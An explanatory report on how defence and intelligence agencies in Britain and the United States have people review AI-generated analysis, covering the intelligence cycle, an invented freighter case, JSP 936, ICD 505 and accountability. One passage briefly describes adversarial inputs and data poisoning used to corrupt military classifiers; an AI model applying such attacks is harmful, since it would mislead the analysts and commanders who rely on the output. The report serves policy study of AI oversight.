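# Human review of AI-generated intelligence and analysis before defence decisions

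## How AI output enters defence analysis and who reviews it

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to find objects in satellite images, search communications and shipping records, summarise documents and draft reports. The result is AI-enriched intelligence, which derives partly or wholly from machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) or generative AI (software that produces text or images). Human review, usually called "human in the loop", means that a person checks this intelligence before anyone acts on it. British and American rules call for it in various forms.

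Most of the software involved is for decision support. Unlike a weapon that selects its own targets, it offers information or recommendations that a person can accept or reject. The difficulty is whether that person has any real way to tell a good result from a bad one.

The US military now uses such systems routinely. Maven, an image-analysis program at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery and maps, had 20,000 active users by May 2025, according to NGA director Frank Whitworth in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* (2025). The related Maven Smart System has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis tools, according to the AI chief quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). Some 1.5 million Pentagon workers use GenAI.mil, the department's generative-AI platform, and they have used it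 to generate reports to Congress, according to *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026). Outsiders know less about Britain's use of AI. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* (2026) says only that UK agencies are likely to use AI to summarise, translate, profile people and pick out key information.

### The intelligence cycle

Ministers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they delegate the observing, and much of the interpreting, to an intelligence service. *AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst using the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as this kind of delegation. AI adds a further delegation, from the analyst to a machine.

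Intelligence work is usually described as a cycle. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* divides it into four steps. Direction, or tasking, determines what commanders need to know and which satellites, aircraft or agents will look for it. Collection gathers the material. Processing turns the material into intelligence, and includes the analysts' assessment of what it means. Dissemination gets the result to the people who need it, in time and in a usable form. The US Intelligence Community's *How the IC Works* lists six steps, because it separates processing from analysis and adds evaluation at the end. The most demanding product of the cycle is the all-source assessment, a judgement that analysts write for decision-makers using every kind of source available.

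AI is used at every step of intelligence work, though unevenly. For tasking, NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that will continuously offer collection managers options for using satellites. Processing uses AI most because of the volume of material. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence for Intelligence Analysis* (Blanchard and Taddeo, 2023) quotes an NGA director's estimate that examining twenty years of future imagery by hand would take eight million analysts. Blanchard and Taddeo sort the uses of AI into automating tasks such as translation and transcription, filtering and flagging material for analysts, and finding patterns of behaviour.

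AI output can be disseminated without a human check. NGA uses a template that labels some of its products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense reported Whitworth as saying that no human takes part in that template or its dissemination. The label is accurate, but the recipient is the first person who can question the content.

Some practitioners want to drop the intelligence cycle. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination run at the same time and adjust to one another. This would be faster, but it would remove the pauses between steps, when review now tends to happen. Anyone who adopts the idea would need to specify when review would happen instead.

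### What the machine produces and how it goes wrong

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) ranks military AI by whose work it takes over. Junior staff used to spot vehicles in images, while trained analysts found patterns in enemy movements and senior analysts set out scenarios and courses of action. The ranking is also a rough guide to how hard the output is to check.

Researchers at the University of Missouri trained a neural network to search satellite images of some 35,000 square miles of south-eastern China for surface-to-air missile sites. Blanchard and Taddeo report that it matched the 90 per cent accuracy of human analysts and worked eighty times faster. A detector can raise false alarms, miss objects, mislabel them or put them in the wrong place. Opponents can also cause these errors deliberately. In a UK government concept note of May 2024, Jane Walker and Lucy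 Smeddle describe altered inputs that make a classifier mistake a weapon for a harmless object, and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the examples from which the model learns. An analyst who doubts a detection can check the image, but this catches only false alarms, because nobody routinely reopens the images in which the model found nothing.

Patterns across many records are harder to check, because there is no single image to open and repeating the search by hand would mean doing the work that the agency bought the software to avoid. NGA's ASPEN program aims at "pattern of life" analysis, which establishes how a place or a force normally behaves and picks out departures from it. The US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants similar help with its own data. Its cybersecurity chief told DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data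 troves*, that jobs now taking days or weeks will go much faster. The typical failure is to misinterpret a real pattern. For example, a convoy may leave its base at an odd hour because of an attack or because of roadworks. Missing records also cause errors, whether they are missing by accident or because an adversary hid them, and Walker and Smeddle think people are better than machines at guessing what those records might contain. Blanchard and Taddeo find most commentators pessimistic about using such patterns to predict single events, such as one person's turn to terrorism.

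Language models also write reports and recommendations. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that one of more than 300 AI projects in 2025 had produced the agency's first intelligence report generated entirely by a machine, according to Ujasusi Blog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026). Simple News Channel (2026) reported that Ellis expects the agency to have "AI co-workers" within a couple of years. The best-known error of language models is the hallucination, a false statement written as fluently as a true one. Omission may be worse for a reviewer, because the draft gives no sign of a document that the model ignored. Models can also treat two people or two ships with similar names as one, or state as fact what a source called only possible.

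Asking a model to explain its reasoning helps less than one would hope. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, by practitioners who build AI-based intelligence programs, warns that a model's explanation is not a reliable record of why it reached a conclusion. Reviewers also often have no known answer to check the output against. *Human-centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis* (2023), from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), distinguishes puzzles from mysteries. New information can solve a puzzle, such as where an enemy's tanks are, but an analyst may never settle a mystery, such as what a country's foreign policy will be in ten years, because it depends on human behaviour. Language models make it easy to produce pages of analysis about mysteries.

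### Three decisions inside one phrase

The term "human in the loop" covers separate decisions that need different evidence. System approval is the decision that a model is fit for a stated purpose. Output review is the check of a single result before anyone passes it on or uses it. The decision to act comes after both, and concerns what to do if the result is right and what happens if it is wrong. A sign-off is a named person's recorded acceptance, and it means little unless it is clear whether that person accepted the system, the result or the action.

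NGA's figures show how much system approval can differ from output review. By May 2025 the agency had accredited two models, using criteria it developed for a "model card", a standard summary of a model's purpose and performance. In the same speech, Whitworth spoke of millions of detections a day. Accreditation describes a model's overall performance but cannot establish whether an individual detection, such as a truck, is correct.

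Reviewing AI output does not determine what action to take. A report of weapons on a ship may be correct and still not justify boarding the ship if doing so would wreck a ceasefire, while a weakly supported report may be enough to justify moving a patrol boat ten miles.

Data scientists are well placed to judge whether a system should be approved, because they know which examples trained the model, how it was tested and how often it failed. Whitworth explained in GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* that accreditation at NGA covers accuracy, precision, location errors and "distinction", meaning whether the model can tell combatants from everyone else. Data scientists usually cannot judge whether an informant is lying or whether a cargo makes sense on a given route. Their technical judgement also has limits. Dstl's researchers found controlled experiments less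 useful than they had hoped for measuring whether AI helped analysts, because few military staff were free to take part and nobody could know what would have happened if the analysts had decided otherwise.

Analysts do most of the output review, and they can weigh sources and plausibility. American analytic standards call for much the same in all intelligence work, including a description of source quality, a clear distinction between evidence and assumption, and an analysis of alternatives. But analysts rarely know whether a new image resembles those in the test set, or whether the system's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that results scored 0.9 are right nine times in ten. They can therefore correct obvious faults in the output but not the calculations behind it. Some analysts told Dstl that working beside an AI felt like baby-sitting a narrow-minded genius.

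The senior approver is the executive, official or commander who decides whether to act on the analysis and accepts the risk of doing so. Senior approvers know the stakes and the alternatives, and they may know of a negotiation or an operation that the analyst has not heard about. They usually cannot assess the image, the sources or the test results themselves, so they must rely on other people's assessments.

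Müller and colleagues add integrators, a group that most accounts leave out. Integrators fit a system into an organisation and translate between its developers and its users. Müller and colleagues observe that when something goes wrong, people tend to blame either a design fault or a user error. They are writing about the decision to go to war, but the point also applies to more routine uses. If nobody has the job of explaining an error rate in terms an analyst can use, the data scientist's knowledge doesn't reach the analyst.

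### One report on its way up

Suppose that a navy wants to know what a freighter is carrying. The ship, which has no stated nationality, is invented, and so are the people and the figures. (The subject is not far-fetched: Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, describe a real alarm over a ship's cargo.)

An image detector labels eleven long crates on the deck as missile canisters, with a score of 0.71. A pattern tool flags nine hours in which the ship sent no position signal. A language model takes in both results and forty documents, then writes in a two-page draft that the ship "is carrying" missile parts. The draft cites six of the documents. One is an invoice for guidance components, but it belongs to a different ship whose name differs by one letter. The draft does not cite a port record, also among the forty documents,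 that lists irrigation pipe.

The analyst opens the image and the six cited documents. The story is plausible because smugglers have used this route before. The crates could hold canisters or something industrial, so the analyst adds a sentence saying so and changes "is carrying" to "is probably carrying". The invoice looks genuine, and it is, but the analyst misses the one-letter difference.

A data scientist then does the technical check, confirming that the detector has system approval and that the image is of similar quality to those the team tested it on. In those tests, about three in ten "canister" labels on crates like these were wrong. The data scientist has no access to the invoice, and nobody has tested the language model on matching shipping papers to ships. The note that goes forward reads "system performing within tested limits".

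The executive receives three sentences, which say that analysts assess the ship is probably carrying missile parts, that imagery, movement data and commercial documents support this, and that technical staff have validated the system. The executive must decide by evening whether to have the ship stopped.

| Person | What the person sees | What the person no longer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | The draft, the image, six cited documents | Thirty-four uncited documents; the detector's error rate |
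| Data scientist | The model version, the image, the score, the test results | The invoice; the reasons for suspecting this ship |
| Executive | Three sentences and a deadline | The score, the three-in-ten error rate, the industrial explanation, the uncited port record |

Nobody in this chain skipped a step, but the wording of the report misleads the executive. "Validated" described the software, and an executive will naturally read it as describing the cargo. The supporting evidence is also misleading. Imagery, movements and documents look like separate confirmations, but the invoice concerns another ship and a broken transmitter would explain the silence equally well. The executive lacks provenance, the record of which sources and processing steps produced the result.

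The executive can still ask useful questions. Asking what else the cargo might be would bring back the analyst's sentence about industrial goods, and might prompt someone to look for the port record. The executive can also ask, without any knowledge of machine learning, what harm a few hours' delay would cause and whether a second image could arrive in that time.

The Cipher Brief's contributors say that finished reports tended to omit rival hypotheses and doubts about sources long before AI. They would replace these reports with a searchable log of every judgement, which AI makes practical to keep. They have such systems to promote, and they concede that they don't yet have a long track record. In this case, a log would have preserved the port record, but somebody would still have had to open it before evening.

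### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias means relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants. The analyst in the example may have checked the invoice less carefully because the last thirty drafts had been sound. If so, more accurate models may not solve the problem, because a reviewer who rarely encounters errors has less reason to look for them.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, in which people reject automated output they should have accepted. An executive embarrassed by the irrigation pipe might dismiss the next report, and that ship might really be carrying missiles. Such a rejection is probably harder to notice than a false alarm, because nothing visible happens when it is made.

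Both definitions depend on how accurate the output is. Accepting nearly everything from a detector may be sensible if the detector is very accurate, but would be reckless if it is poor. One person can also err in both directions, trusting a familiar image tool too much while dismissing a language model without considering its output. A single accepted or rejected report is therefore weak evidence about the reviewer. Distinguishing good judgement from bias requires many reviewed results and the truth about each, which may never be known for mysteries or for ships that nobody stopped.

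## What official rules require of the people who approve

Britain's rules for military AI are in one directive, which covers everything from personnel software to weapons. The United States has several documents, and those that deal most directly with analysis bind the intelligence agencies, not the armed forces as a whole. Both countries' rules are fairly precise about the approval of systems but much vaguer about who may reject a single report.

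The British directive is the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (Joint Service Publication, 2024). In it, "must" marks a compulsory step, while "should" marks good practice that staff apply as far as they can. Much of what the directive offers to someone reviewing an individual result is only a "should". The ministry admits in a cover note that the directive is in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply have to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance.

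AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, a plain-text copy of the directive, lists object detection in surveillance and decision-support tools as covered by the rules. Common office software such as Microsoft's Copilot is exempt when the resulting material carries little risk. Using Copilot to tidy a memo about parking is clearly exempt, while using it to summarise forty documents about a suspected arms shipment should not be. The exemption therefore depends on how the software was used, and the analyst may be the only person who knows that.

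### Approving the system

Every use of AI in British defence needs an ethical risk rating, based on the likelihood and severity of harm. The rating determines who must approve the use. Minor and moderate risks stay with the organisation concerned, such as the Army, which can delegate them down. Major risks go to defence-wide bodies such as the committee that approves investments. Severe and critical risks go to the Second Permanent Under-Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. Uses that contribute to physical force, or that are novel or contentious, get special attention.

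The residual risk rating determines who approves. Residual risk is the risk that remains if the controls are in place and working as intended, an assumption that causes problems when the control is a person. Suppose a team rates a ship-identification tool as a severe risk because a wrong label could start a fight at sea. If the team then writes that an analyst will check every label, the rating falls to moderate. Approval moves from the Second Permanent Under-Secretary to the Navy, even though nobody has tested whether the analyst would catch wrong labels.

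An approver can still ask how many wrong labels the analysts catch. Paragraph 87 gives some support for this question because it requires senior leaders to review the ethical risks and keep evidence for their decisions, with advice from suitably qualified and experienced people. But the approval rule does not specifically require evidence that human review works, and a busy team has a strong incentive to assume that it does.

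The ministry accepts that nobody may be able to explain, in terms a person could follow, how a machine-learning system reached a particular answer, and it relies on testing to show the overall level of risk. This is a sensible basis for approving a system, but it is little help to an analyst judging one answer about eleven crates on the deck of a freighter.

Test results also hold only for the conditions tested. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that AI is not reliable outside its intended operating context and that nobody can guarantee error-free behaviour even within it. Teams must therefore tell risk owners and operators what that context is, and must tell the risk owner about any remaining known vulnerabilities. Before reusing an existing model, a risk owner must have access to information about the risks of using it, which should include its known errors and weaknesses. *Redesigning UK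 Defense Procurement for the AI Era*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that a system that tested well can fail six months into use because the data or the adversary has changed. To address this, the directive requires monitoring of performance "at an appropriate rate", but leaves users to decide the rate.

The American counterpart is *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an Intelligence Community Directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the country's intelligence agencies. Each agency must have a process for evaluating AI and approving it for a given use, enter each model in a registry, and audit its AI periodically. A chief AI officer in each agency oversees its AI until the agency retires it. The directive does not require this officer to sign approvals, so an agency could give that job to a board or a programme manager.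 Agencies may waive minimum risk-management practices, but they must normally report each waiver to the intelligence community's chief AI officer within three days.

### The Responsible AI Senior Officer

Britain's JSP 936 requires every major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) lists seventeen bodies that have done so, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office. A RAISO makes sure that the organisation has policies, training and escalation routes for AI, and submits an annual statement backed by auditable evidence. When a system passes from its developers to an operational command, the command's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it.

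The ministry describes the RAISO role as "strategic and facilitative". RAISOs do not develop, test or certify systems, and they are not responsible for assuring a particular system or deploying it in operations. The officials who run each project remain responsible for most risks and escalate the more serious ones. In the freighter example, the navy's RAISO would have been answerable for whether anyone had arranged to test the detector, and for whether the data scientist knew where to raise a concern about the invoice. The RAISO would not have run the test and would probably never have seen the report.

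Before British forces use foreign AI or related data, the RAISO's delegates must also satisfy themselves that it meets British policy. The directive includes AI outputs, as well as software, among the things allies share. On a plain reading, the requirement would cover a machine-generated image report from the American NGA, although it is hard to see how a RAISO's staff could check such reports as they arrive.

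*Laying the Groundwork* summarises statements that defence organisations wrote about themselves, so it is better evidence of what worries RAISOs than of how well the arrangement works. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but also reports that the biggest challenge in every statement was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Senior leaders need those people's advice to review a risk properly, so the conclusion about governance looks premature. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) record that RAISOs were already wondering how they would staff the work.

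The post's name has also changed. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) still called it "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", which sounds more like someone who answers for results. The most practical idea in the 2025 report is the working-level Responsible AI Officer, a role some organisations have already filled. These officers report incidents and can escalate problems to the RAISO. One of them might work close enough to the freighter's analyst to help before evening.

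### What the reader of a report must be told

Anyone in British defence who uses AI to make a document or an image must say so in the product. The ministry followed this rule in JSP 936, which includes a note that a partnership of AI and humans helped to produce the cover page and foreword. Such a statement gives readers little information, since they cannot tell from it which sentences of the foreword AI wrote or what anybody checked.

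In AGORA's copy of the directive, paragraph 40 adds that, for high-risk products, whoever owns the risk of a decision based on the product should have information "available" about the AI's development, use and assurance. This is the directive's most relevant sentence for the executive in the freighter case, who could have used it to obtain the detector's three-in-ten error rate. But it says only "should", and "available" is a weak word. A file on a shared drive would satisfy it, and an executive with a deadline will not look for a file that nobody has mentioned. The paragraph also does not say who decides that a product is high-risk. A detector that the Navy approved as a moderate risk for counting ships can still contribute to a report that somebody uses to decide whether to board one.

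The directive confusingly uses "risk owner" for more than one role. Some risk owners judge, throughout a system's life, whether there is enough evidence to rely on it. In paragraph 40, the term means the person who owns the risk in a particular decision, who may work elsewhere and may never have heard of the system.

Under paragraph 42, when AI gives "advice" to an operator, alternative sources of information and their provenance should be identified, to make clear how much the AI influences the operator's decision. The ministry wants to measure dependence on the AI, but a list of these sources would also help a reviewer check the result. An analyst who had looked for a source other than the draft might have found the port record that listed irrigation pipe. However, the paragraph doesn't specify who should identify the sources, and its subject is the operator, so the analyst could keep the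 list without passing it to the reviewer and break no rule.

American agencies have a similar labelling duty with wider exceptions. ICD 505 requires them to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when AI has produced or "substantially influenced" the data they receive. An agency can omit the notice for operational or security reasons, or to protect its sources and methods. Paragraph 40 of the British directive contains no such exception, although the ministry elsewhere allows security concerns to limit how much people are told about a system.

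The White House's October 2024 Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security went further. It bars agencies from disseminating reports or intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless readers get sufficient warning of that fact. American policy therefore allows an agency to send out an intelligence report that no person has reviewed, as long as the label is clear enough. NGA's template for machine-generated products appears to meet this requirement easily.

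ODNI's older rules for human analysts would have helped the executive more. *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, contains the standards on source quality, assumptions and alternatives. Analysts should describe the quality of their sources, data and methodologies, and acknowledge significant information that contradicts their judgements. The standard also defines words of probability, so that "probably" and "likely" both mean 55 to 80 per cent. To avoid confusion, an analyst may not put a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because confidence refers to the basis for a judgement and likelihood to an event.

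The three sentences that reached the executive would fail this standard in several places. They left out the industrial explanation and all the doubts about the crates, and "validated" described a method without giving its error rate. A detector is a methodology, even if ODNI did not have image detectors especially in mind, and a reader cannot judge its quality without knowing how often it is wrong. Agencies apply the standard in a manner suited to each product's purpose and timeline, so a three-sentence note for a decision that evening would not need the detail of a national estimate, but it could still have included the words "or industrial goods".

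A companion directive, ICD 206, governs how analysts cite and describe their sources. ICD 203 relies on it for standard descriptions of a source's quality, and strongly encourages a short summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the whole source base. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed a supplement on 2 December 2024 on how to cite public and commercial information, including services that use AI. ICD 505 requires agencies, where relevant, to design and deploy AI so that staff can meet both directives, and to keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. These requirements are difficult to meet when a language model cites six of forty documents and does not account for the rest.

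### Who may turn down a single result

The Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025) gives the clearest British account of who approves a piece of analysis, although it comes from outside defence. It is guidance for everyone who commissions, produces or checks analysis in government, and the current edition covers AI. It divides the work into four roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and later accepts it as fit for purpose. The analyst carries it out and tests it. The assurer, who must be independent of the analyst, reviews those tests, runs more if necessary and reports errors. The approver then scrutinises the work of both the analyst and the assurer. A committee can fill any of these roles, but one individual remains accountable for each.

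Under this scheme, approvers must review the evidence of assurance and be confident that the analysis is good enough, and they should challenge the analysts. They approve the work "if the analysis meets the required standard", which implies that they can otherwise withhold approval. For AI and other black-box models, whose inner workings users cannot easily inspect, the approver also signs off that someone has dealt with the risks and ethical questions.

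Two of the scheme's roles were unfilled in the freighter case. The executive was the commissioner, and the analyst filled the analyst's role. The data scientist looks like an assurer but checked only the detector, so nobody independent examined the step from crates and an invoice to missile parts. An assurer who reopened the invoice would have had a fair chance of noticing that the ship's name was wrong by one letter. Nobody acted as approver, unless the executive did so without realising it.

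The Aqua Book allows one person to hold several roles in quick or simple work, but the analyst can never also be the assurer. If time runs short, the assurance statement should report that the checks were insufficient. Yet the Government Analysis Function also accepts that some urgent analysis cannot follow every step, because the need for it may outweigh the risk of poor quality, and it refers analysts to separate guidance. Much defence intelligence is urgent. The Aqua Book seems to be written for models and studies that have an agreed specification and a design stage, and its list of intended readers includes actuaries and statisticians but not intelligence analysts. An intelligence agency could use the book's four roles, but it would have to work out how an assurer can check a report in forty minutes.

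ICD 505 comes closest to an explicit right to reject AI output. It requires that intelligence agency staff have the means, when appropriate, to question an AI's recommendations or findings and to "reject or replace" them. Staff also remain responsible and accountable for the analysis, decisions and outcomes that draw on AI. ODNI gives the power to reject findings to all personnel, which is attractive but also a weakness. An analyst can reject a finding, and so presumably can the head of the analyst's section, but the clause does not settle who prevails if they disagree. Nor does it require anyone to record the rejected finding or the reasons.

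The analytic standards work less directly. Agency heads must ensure that their products meet the standards and must run programmes that evaluate those products. An analyst who thinks a report breaches the standards can complain to a designated person in the agency, and then to an independent ombudsman at ODNI. These arrangements may well improve future reports, but they cannot stop a report that is due within hours.

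Under paragraph 56 of JSP 936, responsibility for an AI system's behaviour does not rest solely with its operator or with the duty holder, the person formally in charge of the activity's safety. The governance chain must also identify who answers for each contributing factor, such as the correctness of the training data. This protects an analyst from being blamed for a developer's mistake. The ministry's stopping rule applies to systems, and requires users to withdraw one that behaves outside acceptable bounds until someone at the right level has reviewed it. The freighter's detector was within its tested limits, so that rule would not have applied.

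American weapons policy does not fill the gap, because it applies to weapon systems and a report that persuades a commander to use force is not one. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, according to The Cove, an Australian Army publication.

None of these defence and intelligence rules specifies who may reject a particular result or what should then happen to it. In Britain, the natural place to add this would be paragraph 58, which already requires an organisation to set out, for every agreed use of a system, where people are involved and who is ultimately responsible, and to look again when the use changes. The organisation could also be required to name the reviewer who can stop a report and the person who is told when that happens. Some units may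 already do this, since the directive allows it.

### Training and allied commitments

The power to reject is of little use to people who cannot tell when to use it. The British directive calls training "critical" for users, and it counts the people who decide whether to employ an AI system as users. They need to learn the system's limits and how far to trust it, by practising on unusual cases in which the system fails and the team has to use other methods. ODNI requires annual training in its analytic standards and leaves agencies to ensure that staff have the AI skills their roles require.

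The most pointed clause on training is in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration is not legally binding, but dozens of states have endorsed it. They undertake to train personnel who use military AI, or who approve its use, well enough to understand what it can and cannot do, partly to reduce the risk of automation bias. The clause usefully includes the people who approve, whom training courses can easily miss, but it sets no test of whether the training has worked.

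NATO's six Principles of Responsible Use for AI, adopted in 2021, are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They call for clear human responsibility but do not assign it to a particular post. The UK Ministry of Defence describes its own principles as closely aligned with NATO's, and in 2024 it was supporting a NATO review board's work on a certification standard for responsible AI. Such a certificate would help people approve systems, but it would be much less help in approving individual reports.

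### What is in force in December 2026

As far as outsiders can tell, Part 1 of JSP 936 is still the British rule, and CSIS treats it as the current directive. The ministry committed to reviewing it at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026.

Part 2, the guidance that the ministry meant to develop during 2024, exists, but the public cannot read it. *Supporting Resources*, a web page for a set of training cards that the defence laboratory Dstl helped to create, lists it as the "Defence AI Ethical Risk Assessment Toolkit" and says it may become available later. Part 1 leaves the framework for assessing ethical risk and further detail on the RAISO's delegated responsibilities to Part 2. Outsiders therefore cannot see whether assessors must produce evidence that human review works before they count it as a control.

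Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes a handbook of practical guidance that the ministry's Defence AI Centre published in 2026. It has templates for model cards and for "system cards", which cover the risks of the whole system around a model. It also sets out who should produce which evidence and how to escalate problems to the RAISO. When Whittaker wrote, the part on law, ethics and governance was unfinished. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow examined the directive's requirements in June 2026 and found eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and the interaction between people and AI. They reviewed the directive's text, so their work can show where the rules are hard to apply but not how often teams fail to apply them.

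In the United States, ODNI signed ICD 505 on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of president. The new administration amended the directive to reflect its own orders, including the repeal of an earlier order on diversity. It kept the clause that requires intelligence agencies to adopt, at a minimum, the restrictions and risk practices of the October 2024 framework. Agencies can waive the practices, but the waiver clause does not mention the restrictions, which include the one on reports based solely on AI.

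The intelligence community's *AI Ethics* page also still listed the framework in 2026. It seems reasonable to treat the framework as still binding, though a website listing is weaker evidence than an order. The evidence that the analytic standards still apply is stronger. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* includes ICD 203 and ICD 206, and according to *IC Analytic Standards*, the Director of National Intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023. Congress has also made some rules on AI compulsory, whoever is president. A statute reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies* requires the Director to keep policies on the agencies' use of AI up to date.

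The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, by contrast, is mostly about speed. It treats slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect systems and allows waivers of internal requirements that are not set by statute, which could include rules on testing and approval. A Pentagon waiver would not obviously cover the intelligence directives, which come from a different authority, but several agencies, including NGA, answer to both. Military staff outside the intelligence agencies have less protection. A planner at a combat headquarters who uses the Maven Smart System may have no equivalent of ICD 505's right to reject a finding.

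The table shows what each set of rules provides. "Not named" means the rules leave the choice of person to the organisation or do not address it.

| Rules | Who approves the system | Who approves the result | Who decides | What each must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Ministry of Defence, JSP 936 | Depends on residual risk: the organisation, a defence-wide body, the Second Permanent Under-Secretary or ministers | Not named | The "risk owner" of the decision, whom the organisation identifies | System approver: the ethical risks, with expert advice. Reader: that AI helped make the product. Decision-maker: how the AI was developed, used and assured (a "should", for high-risk products only) |
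| Government Analysis Function, Aqua Book | The approver, who signs off the risks of black-box models | The approver, after an independent assurer's review; the commissioner then accepts the work | Usually the commissioner | Approver: the evidence of assurance. Commissioner: the limits of the analysis and any remaining risks |
| ODNI, ICDs 505, 203 and 206, with the October 2024 framework | Not named; each agency sets its own process | Not named; any member of staff can reject an AI finding "when appropriate" | Not named | Staff: the appropriate use of each AI tool. Reader: that AI produced or substantially influenced the data, with exceptions; source quality, uncertainty and alternatives; a warning if a report rests solely on AI |
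| NATO principles | Not named | Not named | Not named, but human responsibility must be clear | No specific list; AI must be understandable and traceable |
| Political Declaration | Not named | Not named | Not named | Users and those who approve use: the system's capabilities and limits, through training |

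## Whether signing off makes a person responsible

The usual argument for requiring a human signature on AI output is that a machine cannot answer for its mistakes, so a person must. Stuart Nelson makes this argument in *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a blog post for Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), Australian defence policy requires every AI-enabled function to have an identifiable Accountable Officer, who cannot transfer accountability to a technology. These officers must document each delegation, and each transfer of accountability from one officer to another.

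Sign-off rules tell investigators whom to question after a disaster, but they don't establish that this person could have prevented it. For example, someone could satisfy the rules by signing for a report in a language they can't read.

### Three signatures on one bad report

Philosophers since Aristotle have tied responsibility to knowledge and control. For a person who approves analysis, this usually means three conditions: they could have known the relevant facts, could have refused approval, and had the time and authority to make a refusal effective. The first condition depends on what the person could have known rather than what they knew, because people could otherwise escape responsibility by not looking.

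Suppose the data scientist, the analyst and the executive in the freighter case all sign the report. The navy stops the ship that evening, a sailor drowns during the boarding, and the cargo turns out to be irrigation pipe.

The data scientist knew the detector's error rate and could have added it in a minute, and so is responsible for leaving it out. However, the data scientist never had access to the invoice for the wrong ship, and had authority to judge the detector but not to hold back the report. If the data scientist signed the whole report, the signature would therefore cover a mistake that the data scientist had no way of finding.

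The analyst had the invoice open and could have spotted the wrong letter in the ship's name or refused to pass on the draft. It is less clear whether there was enough time. Reading forty documents at four minutes each takes two hours and forty minutes, so an analyst with one hour would have to leave most of them unopened. Civilian reviewers have the same difficulty. Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, as saying that human overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule. An analyst without enough time is still responsible for telling readers that the check was incomplete.

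The executive had the clearest power to refuse, and had until evening to do so. The three sentences did not reveal the mistake about the invoice, and even good questions might not have uncovered it. But anyone could see that the sentences gave no error rate and no other explanation for the crates, and the executive is responsible for sending a boarding party without asking about either. The executive would be much less to blame if they had asked and received a confident wrong answer. Senior people often decide with this little detail. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) notes that senior commanders may deploy a system with only a generic understanding of it and of the units that will use it.

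Each of the three is therefore responsible for part of what went wrong. Yet perhaps the most damaging word in the report, "validated", came from someone who signed nothing. That person, not the data scientist, wrote it while cutting the report down to three sentences.

Knowledge is of little use without authority, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed long before AI was used in targeting. In May 1999 an American aircraft struck the embassy, which the CIA had mistaken for the headquarters of a Yugoslav military procurement agency. According to the official American account in Nautilus Institute's *Pickering on Embassy Bombing* (2015), the target reviewers never caught the error or consulted anyone who might have recognised the building.

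A CIA analyst with no authority to review targets tried to intervene anyway, according to *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation*, a summary by the media watchdog FAIR. Eight days before the strike, the analyst telephoned an official at the imagery agency to say that the procurement agency was actually about 1,000 yards away. Six more images confirmed the suspicion. The analyst then raised it with military officials in Naples, who could have stopped the strike but said afterwards that the questions had not sounded serious enough to take the target off the list.

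### Blame and the nearest person

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the nearest human operator can take the blame for such a failure despite having had little control over it, while the technology's reputation is protected. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Madeleine Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off the emergency pumps because they wrongly thought that too much water was flowing. Newspapers reported "human error", but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe.

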